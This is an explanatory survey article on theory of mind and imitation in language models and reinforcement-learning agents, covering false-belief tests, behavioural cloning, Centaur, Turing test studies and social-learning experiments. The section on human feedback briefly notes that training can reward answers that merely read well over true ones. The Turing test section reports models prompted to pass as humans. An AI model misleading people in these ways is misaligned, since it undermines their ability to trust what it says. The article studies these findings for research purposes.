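# Theory of mind and imitation in language models and agents trained through interaction

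## What imitation, theory of mind and social competence mean for a machine

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use those states to predict or explain their behaviour. The term originated in research on chimpanzees, was later applied to young children, and is now also used in debates about artificial intelligence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can often identify a story character's false beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the present debate to 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the language model GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of theory of mind without being trained for them. Researchers also study artificial agents that learn by interacting with other agents in games and simulated worlds.

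In both sorts of system, theory of mind is easy to confuse with imitation and social competence. Imitation means producing behaviour because one has observed another agent produce it. Two strangers who open their umbrellas in the same shower are not imitating each other if each is responding to the rain. Social competence is a looser notion that means acting successfully among other agents, whether the task is to cooperate, bargain or just avoid a collision.

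A system can have imitation, theory of mind or social competence without the other two. A customer-service program that has picked up the phrase "I understand how frustrating this must be" from thousands of transcripts, and sends it to a customer who wrote in to say thank you, is only imitating. Another program follows a card game and correctly reports what each player believes about the others' hands, but plays its own cards as though everyone could see them. It has some theory of mind, but it copies nobody and plays badly. Researchers call its skill literal theory of mind. It lacks functional theory of mind, which is the ability to choose actions that suit the particular agent one is dealing with. Two warehouse robots whose makers programmed them to keep right show social competence when they pass each other in a corridor without touching, though neither represents anything about what the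 other wants.

Psychologists have sometimes taken imitation as a sign of theory of mind. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) surveyed studies of whether apes might have concepts such as "want" and "know", based on imitation and other behaviour, and judged that twenty years of such work had made no substantial progress. In people, the two abilities can conflict. *The Transdiagnostic Relevance of Self-Other Distinction to Psychiatry* associates imitation with a blurring of self and other, but attributing a belief to someone when you don't share it requires keeping the two distinct.

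### Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he imputes mental states to himself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do.

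Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a chimpanzee, thirty-second videos of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay outside the bars with a box in the way. In the hardest version, the box was full of cement blocks. The trainer paused the video in its last seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so he could not give the answer away. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors involved the cement blocks, possibly because a chimpanzee is strong enough not to see them as a problem.

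Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah saw a man who wanted bananas and knew how to get them, but they also took three other explanations seriously. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the video, but they could exclude this because every object appeared in every scene. She might have picked what she herself would do in the man's place, in which case her choices should stay the same whoever the actor was. Or she might have recognised a familiar kind of sequence and chosen the picture that completed it. This last explanation also roughly describes a language model, which learns by completing sequences that resemble earlier ones in its training data.

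Premack and Woodruff granted that this experiment could not decide between the explanations. They answered the sequence-completion account by arguing that association works well enough in familiar situations but fails in new ones, where a creature needs something like a theory to form any expectation. Call (2001) proposed an intermediate account, in which chimpanzees learn cues in particular social situations but can also abstract knowledge from them and use it to solve new problems. This ability need not amount to understanding mental states.

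### The Sally-Anne task

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which the test-taker predicts what someone will think or do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi and a bar of chocolate. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted their puppet play to study autistic children in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, and this version gave the task its usual name, the Sally-Anne test.

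In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the marble really, where did Sally put it?) to check that the child has followed the story.

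The task is informative because Anne moves the marble. If it had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally. After the move, the marble is in the box but Sally believes it is in the basket, so a child who considers only where the marble is gets the answer wrong. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) argue in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* that asking about a belief that contradicts reality shows whether the child understands that mind and world are distinct.

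Four- and five-year-olds often pass the false-belief task, but three-year-olds typically fail. They tend to name the place where the object really is, so they score below the 50% expected from guessing between two places. Wellman and his co-authors pooled 178 studies with 591 experimental conditions and found that performance rose with age from below chance to above chance, across countries and many versions of the task. Performance also depended on how the experimenter told the story, for example whether the move was a deliberate trick. A statistical model with age, country and four such features of the task accounted for 55% of the variation in performance. The age trend remained when the task changed, and they took this as evidence of a real change in how children understand belief.

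A second common format uses a misleading container. A child sees a crayon box, says that it holds crayons, and opens it to find sweets. The experimenter then asks the child what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box.

Beliefs can also nest, and the order of a belief is the number of layers. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first order. If Sally saw the move through the keyhole without Anne noticing, Anne still thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Anne's belief is second order, and it is false. The count leaves out whoever is doing the reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives an example in which thinking that Lin is cool is zeroth order, and thinking that Lily thinks so is first order. People find it hard to follow many layers, and Premack and Woodruff put the human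 limit at about four.

### What a valid test must rule out

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most can be passed without representing another's mental state. They set two conditions for a theory-of-mind test, which de Haan and colleagues apply to language models. The other's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own ("nonmerging"), and no process simpler than theory of mind can be enough to explain success ("mentalizing").

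The Sally-Anne task meets the nonmerging condition by design, since the child being tested knows where the marble is and Sally does not. The condition applies slightly differently to a language model. The model reads the whole story, including the marble's move, so the right answer must differ from what the text states as fact.

The mentalizing condition is harder to satisfy. Someone who seems to read a person's thoughts from her gaze may only be responding to a direction in space, so the experiments in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* included a comparison object that looked nothing like a living thing. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for false-belief tests that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball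 will be in the picture. The story is about as hard to follow as the false-belief version, and the correct answer is out of date in the same way, but the question isn't about anyone's mind. A child who passes the photograph test but fails the false-belief test therefore has a more specific problem than difficulty following the story.

According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, Quesque and Rossetti judged false-belief tasks adequate. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, give some reason to doubt even these tasks. They describe a system that tracks, within limits, what others have perceived and believe, without representing beliefs as such. They argue that this system could systematically pass many false-belief tasks.

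Machines can pass tests by cruder shortcuts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, borrow an example from the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. An engineer could make a robot pass with one rule, "if there is a red dot in view, move the arm to the forehead". This would show neither that the robot recognises itself nor that the test is worthless for animals. A language model's training text may include the published stories and their answers, so De Haan and colleagues wrote new items. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, object more broadly that researchers designed the developmental tests with children's shortcuts in mind, and had no reason to ask whether an item differed in kind from everything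 the test-taker had read.

### Three kinds of training

The shortcuts a system is likely to find depend on what its training rewards. Language models are first trained to predict human text. The model reads a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability *p* to the token the human author actually wrote, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when the model was certain of that token, about 0.7 when it gave it an even chance, and about 4.6 when it gave it one chance in a hundred. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to lower the average penalty. This is training to imitate, in a fairly strict sense. Anything that helps predict the author's words lowers the penalty. In a story about Sally, that may be a record of what Sally has seen, or just the fact that similar stories usually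 end with her looking in the basket.

Developers then commonly train the model on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict these judgements, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Training now rewards answers that people approve of, which can teach the model to notice what a person needs. But when the judges cannot tell a true answer from one that merely reads well, training rewards both equally.

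In reinforcement learning among other agents, an agent learns from outcomes rather than by copying an author. It acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to outcomes, such as points in a game. Its policy π is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that it takes action *a* after the history of observations *h*. Training changes π to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Other agents complicate this because the reward also depends on what they do, and if they are learning at the same time, a policy that worked earlier may stop working.

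In most such environments each agent sees only part of the situation, which is called partial observation. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne sees the marble being moved and Sally does not, so the two can act on different beliefs about where it is. If every agent saw everything, nobody would have a false belief about the marble's location, and an agent could predict the others without keeping track of what each had seen. Partial observation therefore makes theory of mind useful, but it does not guarantee that training will produce it. An agent whose partners have always gone back to the basket can learn to expect them there, and this will work well until it meets a partner who secretly saw the marble being moved.

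The three kinds of training overlap in practice. Learning from human feedback often uses reinforcement learning for its last step. Many recent language models also go through reinforcement learning without another agent, in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. De Haan and colleagues tested "reasoning models" trained this way, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering.

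### Two readings of "has a theory of mind"

Specialists do not agree on what "theory of mind" means, and the definition determines whether a system that answers every false-belief question correctly has one. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked a panel of experts on social cognition and found two definitions in use. One is the ability to attribute mental states, and the other is a particular way of doing so, using general knowledge about how minds work (for instance, that mental states differ from person to person). The panel proposed calling the ability "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for that knowledge. Of the panel, 90% agreed with the definition of the ability and 80% with the narrower use of the older term. The panel did not expect the long-standing use of "theory of mind" for both to disappear quickly.

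Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction for machines. A person observes an action *A* and arrives at a mental state *M* by some computation *f*. A model observes the same action and arrives at *M′* by a computation *f′*. One can ask whether *M′* equals *M*, meaning that the model gives the same answers as people, and whether *f′* is the same as *f*. They compare this with multiplication, where a lookup table gives the right products without multiplying anything. A stricter claim is that the shared computation is theory-like, meaning that it uses a model of how mental states produce actions and can run that model backwards to get from the action to the state. Whether people work that way is an open question. Some psychologists hold that we simulate others with our own decision-making, or recognize mental states more directly from visible features.

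Muchovej and colleagues define an internal causal model of minds without requiring it to resemble the human one. The model should be coherent, systematically combining beliefs, desires and costs to predict actions. It should be abstract, so that the same principles apply to fruit in baskets and films at a festival. It should also be consistent between inferring mental states from actions and predicting actions from mental states. If a system is shown Jason crossing a room to a far basket and infers that he thinks the near box holds only fruit he dislikes, it should predict the same walk when given that belief and dislike.

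De Haan and colleagues explicitly take the behavioural side, so for their purposes a system that acts as if it has a skill does have it. On this view, a system that passes the standard story but fails when someone changes a trivial detail still has a weakness, because the failure is part of its behaviour.

Correct answers are therefore direct evidence of the behavioural capacity, at least for the kinds of question tested, but they support the claim of an internal causal model only to the extent that the test has ruled out recall and other shortcuts. As Hu and colleagues observe, most of the favourable findings compare models' answers with people's, while most of the unfavourable ones come from altered questions meant to show how the model gets its answers, and both sets of findings can be correct.

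Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. Developmental psychologists distinguish competence, the understanding a problem requires, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and a grasp of the question. A child who has lost track of the story will fail the Sally-Anne task however well she understands belief, which is why the experimenter also asks her where the marble really is. A model that loses track of a long story can fail for the same reason.

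## Learning to imitate people from their text and choices

Predicting the next token is a form of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict, and so reproduce, a demonstrator's recorded actions. To clone a driver, engineers record what she sees through the windscreen and how she turns the wheel, then train a network to steer the same way when it gets the same view. For a language model, the demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text, the observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

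Call the tokens of a text *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Training lowers the average −log *p* penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which people continue such a text. Suppose 70% of people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that matches these frequencies has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% puts more probability on the correct answer, but its average penalty is 1.39 because 30% of people write the answer to which it gave only 1%. The loss therefore rewards a model for making people's mistakes about as often as people make them.

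### Inferring the writer from the text

Those frequencies depend on who is writing. "Sydney" is a less likely continuation in an atlas than in a story about a pub quiz, so a model can lower its loss by using clues about the author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that when predicting the next word, language models sometimes also infer approximate, partial representations of what an author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

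The reasoning is easiest to see if authors come in a few types. The best prediction is then a weighted average over the types *a*:

*p*(next word | text) = Σₐ *p*(next word | *a*, text) × *p*(*a* | text)

The last term is the probability that an author of type *a* wrote the text so far. The model has no labels showing which type of author wrote each text, but to get the average right it has to behave as if it had estimated this probability.

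Andreas tested this on an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and a third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling the authors, and trained a small network to predict them. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity. Partway through a new article, the probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so the network's output had no coherent set of beliefs overall, but it could keep to one author's beliefs within an article.

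He finds similar effects in networks trained on real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained one on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable. It predicted whether film reviews were favourable with 92% accuracy, though the network had never seen a rating, and fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Stephanie Lin and colleagues collected questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the model must already have had some of the correct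 answers available, and the prompt changed which sort of author it imitated.

A sceptic can reply that surface regularities in text would produce all these results. In the toy encyclopedia, an author's beliefs are just a list of propositions that tend to appear together. A network that had learned only these co-occurrences would pass both of Andreas's tests, so the tests cannot distinguish it from a network that represents belief. Likewise, "broke after a week" and "want my money back" often occur in the same review, and the sentiment unit may just track such patterns of words. Andreas acknowledges that someone might build a purely syntactic model that explains some of his evidence. He also reports clear failures. When asked to continue the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", a version of GPT-3 repeated it and then explained that she always made it for the narrator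 as a child.

The experiments that changed a network's internal state are stronger evidence than the probes, because they show that the network uses the information when it writes. They don't settle whether that information is about a mind or about words. The two accounts imply different results when a character's beliefs and aims combine in a way that no earlier text resembles, because word patterns then give little guidance while a model of agents still gives some. The cross-entropy loss can't settle the question either, because word patterns and a model of agents get the same loss wherever they predict equally well.

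### Why small errors grow

A language model learns to predict the next word from text that people wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own words, which may be unlike the text it learned from. A model trained to imitate recordings of a person driving has the same problem. A competent driver rarely strays to the edge of the road, so her recordings contain few views from there and little about how to steer back. If the model drifts slightly to the right, the view is unfamiliar, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

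Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let a task last *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let *J* be the expected total cost. Let ε be the clone's average error rate in the situations that the demonstrator meets. The cost of the clone's policy π and of the demonstrator's policy π* then satisfy

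*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *T*²ε

With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, the extra penalty is at most 20² × 0.01 = 4, out of a possible 20. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the extra penalty would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

The figure of 4 is a worst case, but a clone can reach it. An average error rate of 1% over 20 steps could come from a 20% chance of error on the first step and none afterwards. If a first-step error ruins the whole run, the expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the errors are spread evenly and each still ruins the rest of the run, the expected cost is about 2. The bound soon becomes uninformative as tasks get longer. Over 1,000 steps at the same error rate, it allows an extra cost of 10,000, although a run can cost at most 1,000. Errors are also harder to define in prose, where many different next words would do.

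DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, addresses the cause of the drift through interaction with the expert. The clone first learns from demonstrations, then acts for itself and makes its own mistakes. The expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and the clone retrains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the training data cover the situations the clone actually reaches. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

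If ε is instead the error rate in situations that the clone itself reaches, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the 20-step example, the bound is 0.2 when *u* is 1 and 0.6 when *u* is 3. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a driver goes over a cliff, *u* is 20 and the bound returns to 4. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports that DAgger removes the squared term when mistakes are recoverable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that being able to question an expert does not help in the worst case.

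DAgger-like methods have outperformed plain cloning in many experiments. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that these comparisons typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function, so compounding errors may not explain the whole difference. Training a language model on human feedback resembles DAgger in that people judge text the model itself produced. But a judge who picks the better of two answers gives much less information than an expert who shows what to do at every step.

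### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Researchers have also trained models to imitate people's choices directly. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of psychology experiments. *Nature* published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The transcripts cover 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and planning, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The team kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They computed the loss only on the tokens that recorded a person's response, so the model was trained to predict what participants did and not the instructions they received.

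The team held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On these participants' choices, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the choice a person made a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and psychologists' own models, each written for a particular kind of task, averaged 0.56 (about 57%). The gain on any one choice is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

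Centaur also did well on experiments absent from its training. In one well-known task, participants fly imaginary spaceships to distant planets for treasure. When the story changed to magic carpets, Centaur's penalty was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. In a task with three options, where Centaur's closest training examples had two, the penalties were 0.42 and 0.98. Simple recall of the training transcripts would not explain these results, although the carpet task has the same underlying structure as the spaceship one.

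A model can match a population without matching a particular person in it. Suppose half of all participants repeat whichever choice was rewarded last time and the other half plan ahead. A model that always blends the two strategies matches the average but doesn't resemble any participant. A model that repeats in half its runs and plans in the other half matches the population, but to match a particular participant, it has to infer from that person's earlier choices which strategy they use.

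Binz and colleagues have good evidence that Centaur matches the population. They had it play whole experiments with its own choices fed back in, which exposes it to the drift that affects cloned policies. In the spaceship task, some of its runs looked like pure repetition, some like pure planning and some like mixtures, as people's do. The evidence about individuals is more indirect. Centaur can use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one, but a penalty averaged over thousands of people does not show how well it fits any one of them.

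Centaur's critics focus on whether it understands the people it imitates. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that the same method could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's developers compare its outputs with people's and assume that this is enough. It argues that a claim to resemble human thinking should also rest on a comparison of mechanisms, and that artificial neural networks differ fundamentally from brains.

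Binz and colleagues offer some evidence beyond matching choices. Centaur's internal activity predicts participants' brain scans better than Llama's does, and its uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it. The researchers also tested it on a study in which participants guessed the moves of either a human or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur guessed 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones, a pattern like that of the original participants. But we would expect this from a network trained on human choices, whatever goes on inside it. The critics seem right that good prediction does not amount to a theory of how people choose. Their case is weaker against using Centaur to predict choices or to find where existing theories go wrong, which its makers also propose.

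### Passing for a person in conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Two years later, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a stricter three-party format. A judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They ran the test with 126 undergraduates and, separately, with 158 people recruited online. When a prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. With only a basic instruction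 to take part in the test, the rates were 36% and 38%.

A perfect copy of a person would win half the time in this format, because the judge could only guess. The persona's 73% rate therefore means that it fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges tended to answer "human" when someone made small typing errors, didn't know something or avoided sounding formal. A model can learn all of these habits from text. The judges were also talking to strangers, so the model only had to be a believable person, not a particular one. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online judges, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus.

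A later replication, also described by Dolan, extended the conversations from five minutes to fifteen and used 205 new participants. Judges still chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%. Machines are still easier to detect when they speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best system's English for human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers.

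The effect of the persona prompt fits Andreas's picture, in which a prompt specifies whose words the model should predict. It also raises a doubt about the models' understanding, because the researchers had worked out for them what appearing human would take. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

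Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, though the platform also told it to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail, because Finnish is scarcer in training data than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges were undecided. With so few games, the test could fail to detect a real difference even if judges were right twice as often as they were wrong.

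When the judges went by style, for example by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures a relation between an imitator and its judges, and that changing either would change the result. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model used climbing slang fluently but was unconvincing about fear.

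The Finnish result weakens Bergen's suggestion, since a newer model could evidently describe a convincing human without being told how. But this is knowledge of what people in general find convincing, because the model wrote its persona before any judge had typed a question and used the same one for every judge.

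## How reinforcement learning agents come to imitate others

Unlike a cloned policy, an agent trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded only for its own results, so it gets no direct reward for watching a more skilled agent nearby. People often watch others even without such a reward. For example, a visitor looking for lunch in an unfamiliar town may follow the office workers at noon, though no one rewards her for following them.

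Copying is worth learning only when it gets the agent something it could not easily get alone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, a 2022 preprint from DeepMind, argues that an expert is irrelevant to an agent that sees its whole environment, learns a separate value for every situation, and earns rewards that the expert's behaviour does not affect. What such an agent sees already determines which action is best. A visitor to a city, by contrast, might follow office workers to lunch because she can't see which restaurants are good. Partial observation therefore matters for imitation as well as for theory of mind.

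### Why an expert in view may teach nothing

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called Goal Cycle to make copying worthwhile. It is a 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles that look identical. An agent earns one point for the first tile it reaches and one for each further tile in the correct order, but loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. It can't see the order, so most clumsy attempts lose points. Agents change colour from red to blue as they collect rewards, so a novice can see which ones are doing well.

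The researchers trained experts by starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it, then put novices in the same world at the full penalty. The experts gained nothing by teaching, and copying itself earned the novices no reward. Ordinary reinforcement learners made no use of the experts. In every training run they took the point for the first tile and then stopped, as agents trained alone did.

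Ndousse and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler case, in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and only the goal pays. A standard reinforcement learning method changes the network's settings in proportion to

Σₜ *R*ₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Here ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the chosen action *a*ₜ more likely, and *R*ₜ is the reward the agent collected after taking it. Suppose a novice watches an expert open the door but never reaches the goal. Every *R*ₜ is zero, so the sum is zero and the novice's policy does not change, even though it has seen the most useful event of the episode. Goal Cycle gives a reward for the first tile, but the same difficulty applies to the rest of the route, because the novice gets no reward for seeing an expert reach the second tile.

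The remedy was to give the network a second task besides choosing actions, which was to predict its next observation from the current one and its own action. The penalty was the average difference between the predicted view and the real one. If the expert opened a door that the network had predicted would stay shut, the penalty was above zero even if no one had earned a reward, and training adjusted the layers that the two tasks shared. To predict a view with an expert in it, the network also had to predict where the expert would step, although no one had labelled which coloured squares were agents.

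Reward still determines what a novice does, so the prediction task does not make it copy anyone. But when an expert was present, novices with the added task outscored it by the end of most runs. They had learned to wait while the expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, and to follow it once it had found the order. Results varied a good deal between runs, and some novices learned nothing. Agents that had the prediction task but no expert still stopped at the first tile, so the gain required both. When the experts were mediocre, novices beat them in only one run in five, though they still did better than agents trained alone.

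Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained social learners, without further training, to a four-goal version of the game and to two larger worlds, one of them a maze, where walls hid a single goal. Each new world included experts skilled in it. Three goals allow two cyclic orders and four allow six, so a habit learned on three goals is of little use with four. The original three-goal experts repeatedly took the wrong order in the four-goal game and ended with large negative scores. Agents trained to imitate recordings of those experts did worse than the experts in all three new worlds. The social learners did better than both groups in the four-goal game and the maze, because they had learned to follow whoever seemed to know the way.

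Over a long training run, one novice first learned to explore for itself, but after about 500,000 episodes it came to depend on the experts and stopped exploring when none was in view. Not exploring is a safe choice when mistakes are heavily penalized. Ndousse and colleagues corrected this dependence by having the agent train alone in 75% of episodes. It could then solve the three-goal game by itself, better than agents that had only trained alone, and it still used experts when they were present. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong tiles, agents did not learn to rely on experts.

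### Remembering a route after the expert leaves

Following someone is a limited form of imitation if it stops when they leave. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the DeepMind work, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) set out to train an agent that could repeat a route alone after watching it once. They use "cultural transmission" to mean that one agent picks up knowledge from another and retains it.

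GoalCycle3D is a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. Each episode has a new layout and a new hidden order for visiting the spheres. The agent gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere, and following the order in either direction earns the same reward. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The agent senses its surroundings with simulated laser beams and can walk, turn, jump and crouch. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order.

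An agent that imitates by watching has to turn what it sees of another body into movements of its own. Imitation researchers call this the correspondence problem. Behavioural cloning avoids it by training on the demonstrator's own observations and actions.

Bhoopchand and colleagues combined five components:

- Memory. The network carries information forward from one moment to the next, so that it can store a route.
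- An expert in the world during training.
- Expert dropout. At each step there is some chance that the expert disappears from view or reappears, so an agent that remembers the route earns more than one that only follows.
- An attention loss. During training, the network must also predict where the other player is relative to itself. This does the job of Ndousse and colleagues' prediction task, but concentrates on the other player. The true position serves only to mark the prediction, so the finished agent doesn't need it.
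- Automatic domain randomisation. The training program widens the range of tasks as the agent improves, with larger worlds, rougher ground, more obstacles and changes in the bot's speed and reliability.

### The transmission score

To measure how much passes from expert to agent, the team ran the same trained agent in three conditions and compared its scores. *A*_full is its score when the expert stays for the whole episode, *A*_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and *A*_solo its score with no expert. *E* is the expert's own score. The cultural transmission score is

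CT = ½ (*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½ (*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

Suppose the expert earns 20 points in an episode. Some possible agents would then score as follows.

| Agent | *A*_full | *A*_half | *A*_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
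| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cannot do the task at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that follows but forgets scores ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20 = 0.75. According to the preprint, the score does not separate this agent well from one that both follows and remembers imperfectly. A score of zero is also ambiguous, since the agent may be unable to learn from an expert or may have nothing left to learn.

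The team trained an agent on four spheres in a small empty world, without widening the range of tasks. The agent first learned to move about, then to follow the bot, which raised the score to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and the score approached 1. Finally it learned to test possible orders for itself and no longer needed the bot, so the score fell back towards zero while the agent's points kept rising. It became slightly more efficient than the bot, which always walked to the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

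An agent trained without an expert never reached this stage, so in this setting imitation led to independent problem-solving. But this last stage is undesirable for researchers who want an agent that keeps imitating. Widening the range of tasks prevented it. The training program made the tasks harder when the agent's score rose above an upper threshold and easier when it fell below a lower one, which kept the agent in worlds where the expert was still useful.

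### Which components were necessary

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the components one at a time and trained each version ten times. On five-sphere tasks, removing the expert, the memory or the attention loss reduced the agent's score to zero. Without an expert, the agent learned to avoid the spheres, much as Ndousse and colleagues' solitary agents stopped after one tile. Without the attention loss, it treated the expert as background noise.

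Without dropout, the expert never disappeared, and the agent learned to follow from less experience but did not learn to remember. Gradually widening the range of tasks also mattered a great deal in worlds with many obstacles. An agent trained at full difficulty from the start hardly learned, and one trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds did well only on some tasks.

The researchers call the set minimal only for their own setting. They suggest that a simpler world or a stronger learning method might make the attention loss unnecessary. The method also assumes that the expert is visible, the first reward is easy to find, and the correct order stays the same throughout an episode.

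### Human demonstrations and recall

The agent trained without human data, so a human demonstrator tested whether it could learn from someone unfamiliar. The team recorded a member who knew the correct order walking the route in each test world, then replayed the recording as the expert. The person took a few seconds to get their bearings and, unlike the bot, did not repeat exactly the same path. The agent reached a transmission score of 0.85 on four-sphere tasks in empty worlds, and it scored lower with five spheres.

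A recording cannot react to the agent, and, as Bhoopchand and colleagues note, a test with one team member gives little evidence of how the agent would do with other people. Still, the result shows that the agent's skill did not depend on the bot's particular way of moving.

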